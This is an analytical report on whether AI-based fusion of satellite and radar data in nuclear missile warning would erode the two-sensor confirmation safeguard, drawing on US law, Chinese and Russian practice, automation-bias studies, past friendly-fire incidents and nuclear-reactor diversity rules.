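| Ground software for the new satellites | Under development | Infrared with infrared |
| Matching satellite detections with radar tracks | In use, according to Saltini and colleagues | Infrared with radar |
| Cotton's 2025 testimony | Plan | Not specified |
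| Correll's call for fusion | Goal | Satellites with intelligence |
| Golden Dome command software | Inference from its task | Probably infrared with radar |
| AI platform in the Senate's 2026 bill | Left out of the law | Not specified |

### How much the AI forecast rests on

The prediction that AI will fuse US warning data comes from outside the government. Saltini and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that "we can assume" strategic warning systems will use AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They based this on STRATCOM's priorities, hints in official documents and the work of research centres, explaining that much of the system is classified and that they had "connected the dots".

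Some of their evidence is only loosely connected to their claims. They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with US nuclear weapons laboratories as signs that the integration of AI is already under way. OpenAI's models were to help researchers at the laboratories, and Anthropic was testing what its model could do in the nuclear field and what risks that posed. Neither project, as they describe it, involves missile warning. They support the claim that AI could fuse data from several sensors more quickly with a study of fault warnings in electrical grid equipment. They also expect a naval data link to use AI, though they acknowledge that its manufacturer does not mention AI.

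Their forecast may well be right. Missile warning involves a lot of data and very little time, and officials have clearly said they want to use AI. But the forecast is about the general direction of technology, and it leaves open the design choice on which dual phenomenology depends. A system could use AI to clean up the infrared data and a different model to clean up the radar data, then display both results. This would bring AI into strategic warning while preserving two confirmations.

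The choice may come soon, because the United States is only now replacing many analogue parts of its nuclear command system with digital ones, according to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. Hays sees AI as both the greatest opportunity and the greatest challenge in this work, and complains that too many organisations share responsibility for it. This matters for sensor fusion because one organisation may buy the satellites' software and another the command centre's, with neither responsible for keeping the two sensors' evidence separate.

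### What US law and policy cover

Congress adopted its first policy on AI in nuclear command in December 2024, in Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Under the section, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The requirement covers "the functionality of weapons systems", "the validation of communications from command authorities" and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

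None of these examples is missile warning. The communications they mention carry orders down from the president, not warnings up from the sensors. The examples suggest that the general phrase does not protect dual phenomenology, although a lawyer could argue that it does because dual phenomenology is itself a nuclear safeguard. The drafters are unlikely to have forgotten detection and warning, which, as Hays notes, come first among the five essential functions of nuclear command and control in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

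The drafting history also suggests that Congress left warning out on purpose. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, describes the policy in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons. Encode is an interested party, but it had no obvious reason to play down its achievement.

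Section 1638 is also fairly weak as law. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which catalogues AI legislation, lists it under a title that begins "Sense of Congress", a form legislators use to state an opinion or policy. The wording quoted above describes what AI "should not" do and sets no test that a warning system must pass.

The executive branch has made a broader promise. Cotton told the Senate that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" ought to include missile warning, since a warning would be the main information behind such a decision. This is the only American commitment since 2024 discussed here that plainly covers more than the launch order.

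Keeping a human in the loop is a different safeguard from requiring a second kind of sensor. If an officer reads one fused score and passes it to the NORAD commander, a human has taken part at each step, but the commander may have only one piece of evidence. A machine could also require both a satellite and a radar detection and then launch without asking anyone, which would violate any commitment to human control even though it met the two-sensor rule.

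Bills introduced in 2026 concentrate on launch. The AI Guardrails Act, published by Senator Slotkin's office (2026), would forbid the Defense Department to use AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would instead prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

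"Decision" covers earlier steps than "execution" does, so someone could argue that an AI score convincing enough to settle the matter had in effect made the decision. But the wording more naturally means that a person must choose, whatever the software's output. The committee didn't even adopt Senator Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, though targeting is closer to the launch decision than warning is.

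Other parts of the committee's draft would be useful if they applied to warning. The draft would require autonomous weapons to keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. Warning systems don't select targets, so the rule wasn't written for them, but a similar record for warning software would show which sensor each part of a score came from. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A list of near misses in warning would help fill the gap in public knowledge about false alarms since the 1980s.

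The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that principle in November 2024, when they said humans should remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Like the American bills, their statement did not cover the evidence on which such decisions would be based.

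### Why analysts doubt China's safeguards

China is changing its nuclear forces in a way that makes false alarms more dangerous. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told a House subcommittee that China was shifting towards launch-on-warning, also called early-warning counterstrike, in which it would fire its missiles after its sensors detected an attack but before the first warhead exploded. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China had infrared satellites and several large phased-array radars for this purpose, so it has the equipment for dual phenomenology.

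In an April 2026 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom argued that China probably lacks the safeguard all the same. They reason that officers in the command centre must know which sensor each detection came from to tell whether two sensors agree or one has failed. Machine learning that combines many measurements into one assessment can make that harder. With little time to decide during an apparent attack, operators might then rely on a high-confidence combined assessment instead of checking whether two physically different systems agree.

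Richter and Tom accept that sensor fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep working when a sensor fails and speed up detection. They see dual phenomenology as a deliberate choice to give up some of these advantages for a second, distinct way of identifying an attack.

They set a rather high standard for the comparison, however, by describing the United States as requiring two sources to confirm an incoming missile before retaliating. As far as the public documents show, the American rule governs how confidently officers report a warning, and the president may retaliate without that confirmation. A fairer question about China is whether its leaders would learn that only one kind of sensor had detected an attack.

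### The Chinese papers

Richter and Tom cite three papers to support their claim that Chinese researchers want to fuse sensor data. Xue Guibin and colleagues, who belong to military units at the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, designed a system that combines data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles automatically and more quickly. In 2017 Li Changxi and colleagues described a neural network that fuses data on a missile's characteristics from several sensors into one output. Lin Han and colleagues published a related method in 2018.

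The last two papers use the same kind of network and share two authors, Li Changxi and Lin Han, so they are better evidence of one group's interest than of a national policy. All three papers have "target recognition" in their titles, which can mean picking out a warhead from decoys and debris after a launch is already certain, a missile defence task. Richter and Tom's account doesn't specify whether the sensors were satellites and radars or just several radars. The papers show that military researchers in China have worked on fusing sensor data into a single verdict, but not that the warning system uses such a verdict to confirm an attack.

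Other Chinese studies improve one sensor at a time. In 2021, Liu Hongliang and colleagues proposed a method that reduces false alarms by combining several scans. It looks for repeated detections within the small area where an object should appear next, based on its track. Li Wenjie and colleagues, some of them at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites (2019) and how to suppress them (2020).

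These methods would work just as well in a system that kept separate verdicts. Richter and Tom cite them as examples of the many technical proposals they found for reducing false alarms. They found no specific political or procedural proposals, and conclude that the Chinese military may not want safeguards that would slow its response.

Some further evidence points to this emphasis on speed. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and missiles on high alert as essential and barely mentions false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing a real attack. More recently, an official at a research academy of China's missile force received praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. Several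 Chinese analysts expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

Chinese writers have also warned about false alarms. In 2021 an expert in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate nuclear retaliation. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation, but they are concerned about the evidence that reaches the people who decide.

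Richter and Tom also looked at Chinese research on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which give off so little heat that satellites have difficulty confirming them. If China were prepared to launch nuclear weapons on warning of such an attack, it would often have only radar evidence. But Chinese military authors mostly discuss this research as a way to shoot down the aircraft and missiles, and Richter and Tom conclude that it probably serves air defence.

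### What would show that China keeps two verdicts

Richter and Tom name three kinds of evidence that would make dual phenomenology more likely. The first is evidence that fused results only advise or support Chinese operators and are not the basis for using nuclear weapons. The second is the use of "dual algorithms", in which separate AI models each assess data from one type of sensor. The third is Chinese leaders discussing false alarms more, which would suggest that political or regulatory safeguards might follow. Richter and Tom found little of this evidence in Chinese journals or public debate.

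Separate algorithms for each kind of sensor would be the best evidence, because each kind would still give its own verdict, although the two models could make the same errors if they were trained on the same simulated attacks. A rule that the fused result is only advisory would be less reassuring, because officers may follow the fused score anyway if it is the only thing on the screen. Speeches about false alarms would show that leaders understood the risk, but not how they had arranged their sensors.

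The lack of such evidence is only a weak sign that China does not require two separate detections. A country with that rule would have good reason to keep it secret, since an enemy who knew the procedure could try to blind one of the sensors. The United States also keeps its highest-level requirements secret.

Richter and Tom acknowledge much of this. They write that it is difficult to assess "with high confidence" whether China has a dual phenomenology requirement, and that research on data fusion does not necessarily mean it has none. In their summary, they write that China "likely lacks" the safeguard, but in their conclusion they claim only that it does not seem to be pursuing robust requirements as a strategic priority. The evidence supports this narrower claim better.

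China may nevertheless reach a fused system sooner than the United States. Saltini and colleagues point out that China's nuclear command system is simpler and has less Cold War equipment, so it can adopt new technology quickly. But China has less experience running satellites and radars together and, unlike the United States, has no published record of false alarms from which to learn how the two kinds of sensor fail.

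### When Russia may rely on radar alone

Russia also has both kinds of sensor, but its officers may not always wait for reports from both. A book edited by Pavel Podvig, which Barrett and colleagues cite, implies that a satellite report is an important part of the warning in calm periods, but that a radar report could be enough when Russian forces are on high alert.

This is almost the reverse of the American exception that Cammarota described, in which the single source would usually be satellites because they detect a launch first. A Russian warning based on radar alone would come later in the missile's flight and leave leaders less time, but it would include a measured track and a predicted impact point. It could also contain radar errors, with no infrared report to check it against.

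Russia had to rely partly on radar because its older satellites mainly watched the missile fields in the continental United States and could not be counted on to detect a missile fired from a submarine. In 1995, a radar report of a Norwegian research rocket reached President Yeltsin even though relations with the West were fairly calm. This shows that radar alone could start the process of deciding whether to launch, but not that it would have been enough for a launch.

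Both parts of the network have since had serious gaps. The last of the old satellites stopped working around the beginning of 2015, and Russia did not launch the first of its new Tundra satellites until that November, so for most of the year it could detect a missile attack only by radar. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged one of Russia's large warning radars, at Armavir in the south. These events show that Russian officers have had to plan for losing one kind of sensor, but they do not establish how well either part of the network was working in 2026.

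The doctrine described in the book lets Russian leaders consider a nuclear strike after an attack on a warning radar in a crisis, but Russia did not respond to the damage at Armavir with nuclear weapons. Its officers knew that drones had caused the damage during a conventional war, which made it poor evidence that American missiles would follow. Software that recorded only that the radar had stopped sending data could not have distinguished this attack from one meant to precede a missile strike.

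The book appeared in 2001 and Barrett and colleagues' article in 2013, so neither can show whether Russia now uses machine learning to combine its sensors. If it does, its practice in a crisis would require a network trained mostly on satellite and radar data together to produce a reliable result from radar alone, when Russian forces were most ready to act on it.

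## What people can check after the data are combined

NORAD's officers can catch a mistake in a missile warning only if they have evidence to examine. Software that merges satellite and radar data may give them a clearer picture, but it may also hide the details that would reveal an error.

### Two conferences on the same launch

Suppose infrared satellites detect what look like six missiles leaving a field in western Russia. Ten minutes later, the radar in Greenland shows one faint track, which its crew think may be space debris.

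If the officers on the conference hear from each crew separately, they learn that the radar has found at most one of the six missiles. They can then ask whether the radar is working, whether all six missiles should be in view by now, and why the radar crew doubt the track. If software instead combines the data first and matches the radar track to one of the launches, every officer's screen shows six missiles and a confidence of 97 per cent.

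| Question | Officers with separate reports | Officers with only the fused track |
|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of sensor detected the missiles? | Satellites detected six, and radar perhaps one | They can't tell |
| If radar found nothing, could it have seen the missiles? | The crew know the radar's coverage and condition | They can't tell |
| Do the two sensors agree on the launch point and the number of missiles? | They can compare two answers | They have only one answer |
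| Did the sensors report in the expected order? | Each report has its own time | The track may show only when it began |
| Did the satellite report prompt the radar's? | The radar crew can say | They can't tell |
| Does the confidence figure already include intelligence about the crisis? | They weigh the intelligence themselves | They can't tell unless the designers have told them |
| Which site should they question? | The one whose report looks doubtful | They don't know where to start |

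Officers looking at the fused track can still telephone the sites, as NORAD's staff did during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. But the call helps only if the crew at the site can see what their own sensor detected, because a crew looking at the same fused track will just confirm it.

The 97 per cent is also hard to interpret. If half the events in the software's training data were attacks, and the software is perfectly calibrated for that mixture, 97 per cent means only that the data are about 32 times as likely in an attack as otherwise (0.97 ÷ 0.03). If the probability of an attack was one in 10,000 beforehand, as in the earlier crisis example, it is now about 0.3 per cent. An officer who reads the figure on the screen as the chance of an attack will overestimate it by a factor of about 300.

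Adding people to the call doesn't restore the missing evidence. If the officers know nothing about the event except the score, their opinions can't change the probability of an attack:

p(attack | score and opinions) = p(attack | score)

If ten officers read the same combined number, their agreement doesn't confirm the warning, just as counting one satellite report twice wouldn't. Extra people help if they have information the software lacks, such as the date of a foreign space launch, but they can't work out from the combined number what the radar detected. Combining the data may also remove a useful clue. In June 1980, officers became suspicious partly because the command posts' screens disagreed, but a single fused track would look the same at every post.

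### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on the system's wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no alert.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

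Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. For AI advice, the estimated rate was 19 per cent among people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent among those with some familiarity, and 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people relied on the advice rather than how often it misled them.

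For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, as estimated by a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and practice scores.

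The result is encouraging because it suggests that future officers are less likely than other young people to follow a machine's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues think training may be the reason, but acknowledge that their experiment can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, so they had less reason to take advice. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing.

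These error rates come from rounds in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which one of the aircraft's three identifying features was completely hidden, because participants couldn't verify the answer. An officer with only a fused track is closer to the situation of participants in the harder rounds. In the nine-country experiment, people given AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in those rounds.

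### Whether explanations and confidence figures help

Both experiments also varied how reliable the adviser seemed. Some participants read that it had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for the well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for the one still being tested. The comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

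Trained people can therefore make some use of information about reliability. But both experiments described the adviser's reliability as a whole and gave participants no figure for each aircraft, so the results don't show whether officers would respond sensibly to a confidence figure of 97 on one track and 60 on the next.

Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage people to check the output independently. An explanation such as "the plume matches a known missile" may help an officer understand a fused score, but it comes from the same software as the score and does not add a second observation.

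A good record can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People might therefore check warning software least carefully when it fails after working well for ten years.

### When people dismiss a correct warning

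People can also reject correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4 per cent of their rounds and members of the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group followed wrong advice.

These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of all rounds came with AI advice, so about 520 of the easier rounds would have included it. Kahn and colleagues counted 516. They say they analysed only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant, but that should have left about half as many. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The same problem would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, because participants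 who had already chosen the wrong answer couldn't switch to it.

*Bolt Out of the Blue*, by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley in War on the Rocks, describes how two US Army privates in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft on radar on the morning of 7 December 1941. They checked their equipment, found no fault and reported the detection. Headquarters told them the aircraft were friendly bombers, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor followed.

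Nuño and Standley expect nuclear warning crews to look for harmless explanations too, because a surprise attack seems so unlikely. An enemy could exploit this by spreading a plausible story, or by causing false alarms until crews stopped taking them seriously. A high fused score might make a real warning harder to dismiss. Nuño and Standley also object to software that reports an event only if several sensors agree, because it will miss more real events. Showing officers each sensor's report avoids that problem, since they can see a single detection while they wait for another.

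On 3 July 1988, the US warship Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, gives a narrower account based on the official investigation, in which Aegis supplied accurate altitude data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

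Aegis didn't display how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work this out during combat by comparing altitudes from different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built the system, had argued for displaying the rate. Managers objected that the screen had little room, that the extra figure might overload operators and that the radar's measurements might not be good enough. Later studies attributed the crew's error to too much information and awkward displays. If they are right, the crew needed software that processed more of the data for them.

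### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects and shows operators the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot display identified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent a coded identification request and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings.

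The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover those from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft didn't answer the identification query, which seemed to confirm the classification, but its identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification mode that coalition aircraft also used. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

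In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what happened after the Tornado's loss. Commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Radio interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode this allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

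The second look gave officers control over the launchers but no additional evidence about the track. An Army board decided that the officer had enough information to stop the engagement after the launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley counts two mistaken engagements out of 11. Ding counts three out of 12, but Patriot didn't fire in the third, when an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of enemy missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. Even a very low error rate could produce a tragedy when friendly aircraft so greatly outnumbered enemy missiles, and missile warning has the same problem on a larger scale.

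The board also criticised the system's largely automatic operation and recommended giving operators more control. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the sky. A general asked Hawley's organisation how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as scripted.

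The Patriot shootdowns show how hard it is for trained people to challenge a machine's output when they have little other information, but they are an imperfect comparison for missile warning. Patriot crews could fire and had about a minute to decide, whereas NORAD's officers advise the president and usually have longer. Each Patriot track also came from a single radar, so the shootdowns weren't failures in combining satellite and radar data.

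Software designed for one job can be dangerous in another. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile defence system designed for nuclear war, when the military would accept much greater risks. Hawley argues that the mode was unsuitable where many friendly aircraft were flying. Fused tracks from a missile defence system could be similarly unsuitable for confirming a nuclear attack.

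### Human checks in SI 534-16

STRATCOM's 2011 instruction relies on human checks as well as software. Most of the checks Hayes quotes belong to the theater system, so they don't show how NORAD confirms an attack on North America.

In the theater conference, the Missile Warning Center and the forces at risk hear a unit's voice report at the same time, so the forces can take shelter before the center has decided whether the launch is real. In its summary, the center points out any information it knows to be false. If the center can't join, the unit that made the report gives the summary, so there is no second opinion. Polling the participants shows who has heard the report but doesn't test whether it is true.

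The two actions needed to release a theater message in peacetime can be as simple as pressing a button twice. The same person can do both, so two-action release isn't a two-person rule. According to the text Hayes quotes, its purpose is to reduce "inadvertent releases". This is narrower than Hayes's own description of it as a way to avoid sharing a detection before anyone has validated it. Requiring a second press guards against accidental release but doesn't stop someone who believes a false launch is real. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow a single action, which removes even that protection.

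When crews cancel a false report, they must announce the cancellation by voice and send a message. If a fault keeps producing false reports, the crew can shut down the equipment that sends them. If crews release two reports of the same launch under different track numbers, they must cancel one so that one detection doesn't look like two.

A false report would be harder to cancel after fusion, because the software would have to identify which tracks were based on it and recalculate them without it.

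Strategic warning does have one voice procedure, "voice tell", in which the sensor units read their data to the Missile Warning Center in a set format if the data lines or Cheyenne Mountain's computers stop working. This would keep the satellite and radar reports separate, because each unit reports its own data. But the definition doesn't cover computers that are running normally while producing a convincing false track, as NORAD's did in November 1979.

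Hayes also suggests that the warning centres use "walkers", staff who move between consoles to collect information and resolve discrepancies. They could be very useful after fusion, because they could compare the combined display with a sensor operator's screen. But Hayes infers this role and quotes no passage that describes it. The word may even mean something else, since he mentions elsewhere a project called Fast Walker that used satellite data on Soviet bombers. This evidence is too weak to count walkers as an established safeguard.

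### What a combined picture saves

The best argument for fusion is that people under pressure are bad at combining data themselves. The Vincennes crew had accurate altitude readings but drew the wrong conclusion. The Tornado inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that air defence systems lacked the links and software to match tracks from different sensors, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Better fusion might have prevented one or both shootdowns.

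Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, think good automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide in a crisis. But they warn that poor automation could make early warning harder to understand and lead people to defer to it instead of using their own judgement.

bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* is more pessimistic. The article from bidt, a German research institute, argues that staff will have so little time to check an AI system's decision that they "can only believe what the machine delivers". It gives no measurements to support this, and officers did manage to check NORAD's false warning in November 1979. But they had the sensor data in front of them, so bidt's prediction is more convincing for officers who have only the fused result.

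Software saves most of the time by matching detections, calculating impact points and removing duplicates, and it can do all of this while still showing what each kind of sensor found. Replacing those findings with a single confidence figure saves only the few seconds it takes to read or hear two short reports, which is a tiny part of the president's decision time in an intercontinental attack.

A few seconds matter more in a submarine attack, but the radar may not have detected anything by the time the officers confer. A single combined figure would then depend almost entirely on satellite data, and officers would need even more to know that radar had not confirmed the warning.

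## Ways to keep two separate verdicts

Officers can compare satellite and radar verdicts only if the software keeps them separate. Telling a contractor to keep the sensors "independent" is too vague, because sensors that rely on unrelated physics can still send their data through the same program. Designers need requirements specific enough for an inspector to catch a violation. The parts of STRATCOM's 2011 instruction that Hayes quotes contain no such requirements for fusion software, but engineers who build reactor controls have worked on a similar problem for decades.

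### A verdict for each kind of sensor

The system must reach one verdict from infrared data alone and another from radar data alone. Engineers set a threshold for each verdict in advance, and a report from one kind of sensor can't change the threshold for the other. An event counts as confirmed only if both verdicts are positive and agree on the launch point and time, so a very strong satellite reading can't make up for a radar that has found nothing.

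Each verdict needs four possible values: the sensor detected a missile, it searched and found nothing, it could not have detected one yet, or it is not working. If the only values were "yes" and "no", a radar would report "no" while the missile was still below its horizon, and an officer would read that as evidence against an attack.

Fixed thresholds sacrifice some sensitivity, because lowering the threshold in the area the satellite reported could let the radar detect a fainter missile. A reasonable compromise is to use the satellite's report to steer the radar beam but keep the usual threshold for the radar's official verdict. If the crew then runs a more sensitive search, the display should mark the result as cued. In the earlier example, a cued report multiplied the odds of an attack by only 49, compared with 950 for an ordinary one.

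A fused model can run as well, provided its output is only advice, which the Jamestown Foundation article lists among the signs of a two-sensor rule. The output can prompt a crew to recheck the data, but it can't confirm an unconfirmed event. It also shouldn't count as a third verdict. If any two of the satellite, radar and fused verdicts were enough to confirm a warning, a strong satellite reading could produce two of them and confirm it without radar confirmation. The drawback is that officers will sometimes have to call a warning unconfirmed when the fused model rates it as almost certain.

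### Provenance on the final display

Provenance is a record of which sensor supplied each part of a combined report. It should also show when the sensor detected the object, whether another sensor cued it, and whether the data are live or part of an exercise. With this record, software can avoid counting one observation twice, and a crew can withdraw a false report and recalculate every track that used it.

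The US system already does part of this. According to the 2011 instruction, the processor that handles incoming reports tracks each message and records it in a journal. But the journal isn't enough once software has merged several observations into a track, so the track itself has to include the list.

This takes storage, bandwidth and space on the screen. Bandwidth matters most in a war, because the links that should survive an attack carry data more slowly than peacetime links. But the full list can stay at the processing centre. Recording one of four verdicts for each of two kinds of sensor takes only four bits, so even a very slow link could carry the part that officers need most.

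### Why separate teams are not enough

Using separate computers and code for satellites and radars prevents a single bug from corrupting both verdicts, but two teams can still make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, is the best-known test of this problem. It concerns a method in which several teams write the same program separately and the system accepts the majority's answer.

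Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification for a simplified missile defence problem. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already run several million cases.

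Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Students from different universities still made some of the same mistakes. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed in all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together.

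Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. To check whether three radar echoes lay on a straight line, a program could calculate the angle they formed, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not always after a computer has rounded the numbers. About half of the faults involved more than one program.

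An average pair of programs failed together about 13 times in a million cases, roughly 36 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. When one program of a pair failed, the other failed too about 2 per cent of the time. In the earlier calm-period example, if even 2 per cent of false satellite and radar reports had a common cause, the probability of an attack after two reports would fall from 47 to about 4 per cent.

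Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. The programs in their experiment were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it incorrectly.

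The comparison with missile warning is also imperfect, because all 27 programs did the same task with the same data. Software that recognises a plume has little in common with software that recognises a radar echo, so the two should share fewer mistakes. The experiment is more relevant to the steps both must perform, such as converting coordinates, predicting impact points and deciding whether a launch is a threat.

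For those steps, the satellite and radar teams need separate specifications as well as separate code, since both teams would reproduce any error in a shared specification. If they use machine learning, they also need training data from different simulators. Knight and Leveson add that hardware designers look for ways their backup systems could fail together and then change the design, rather than relying on chance to make the systems different.

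All this is expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to create, so people have started to experiment with many versions again. However, the earlier tests of AI-written programs showed that these versions still share many errors. A second simulator with its own assumptions about missiles and trajectories would probably cost much more than a second program and do more to make the verdicts independent.

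### What nuclear regulators require

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor automatically when measurements become dangerous. It has redundant channels, but if they all run the same software, one design fault can disable them together. US regulations require designers to use, as far as practical, "functional diversity or diversity in component design and principles of operation". Dual phenomenology also requires two sensors with different principles of operation.

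The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which its staff use to judge digital systems, gives the detailed guidance. The NRC warns that diversity prevents common-cause failure only if designers pair it with independence. Each part of a diverse system must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could defeat that function, or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all. A simulator that generates the training data for both satellite and radar networks would be such a shared tool.

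When a less important system connects to a more important one, NRC staff assess the connection by the standards for the more important one. Under a similar rule, missile defence software that sent merged tracks to NORAD would have to meet the standards for confirming a nuclear attack, even if its designers meant the tracks only for aiming interceptors.

Under the NRC's standard, nuclear plants can rely on testing instead of diversity only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. That is feasible for a very simple device but not for a neural network that processes images. Even a 10-by-10-pixel patch with 256 brightness levels has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Testing such a network therefore could not replace a second kind of sensor under this standard.

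These criteria are guidance, and plants may propose other methods. In 2023 the commission began accepting a wider range of arguments based on risk, so a plant might not need a diverse backup if it can show that a shared failure would not contribute significantly to risk. The NRC cautions that a published method for scoring the diversity of two systems has not been benchmarked, so plants can't use a score alone to prove that two systems are different enough.

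The rules are still changing. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed requiring safety system designs to address common-cause failures, but left the choice of method open. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 30 October 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

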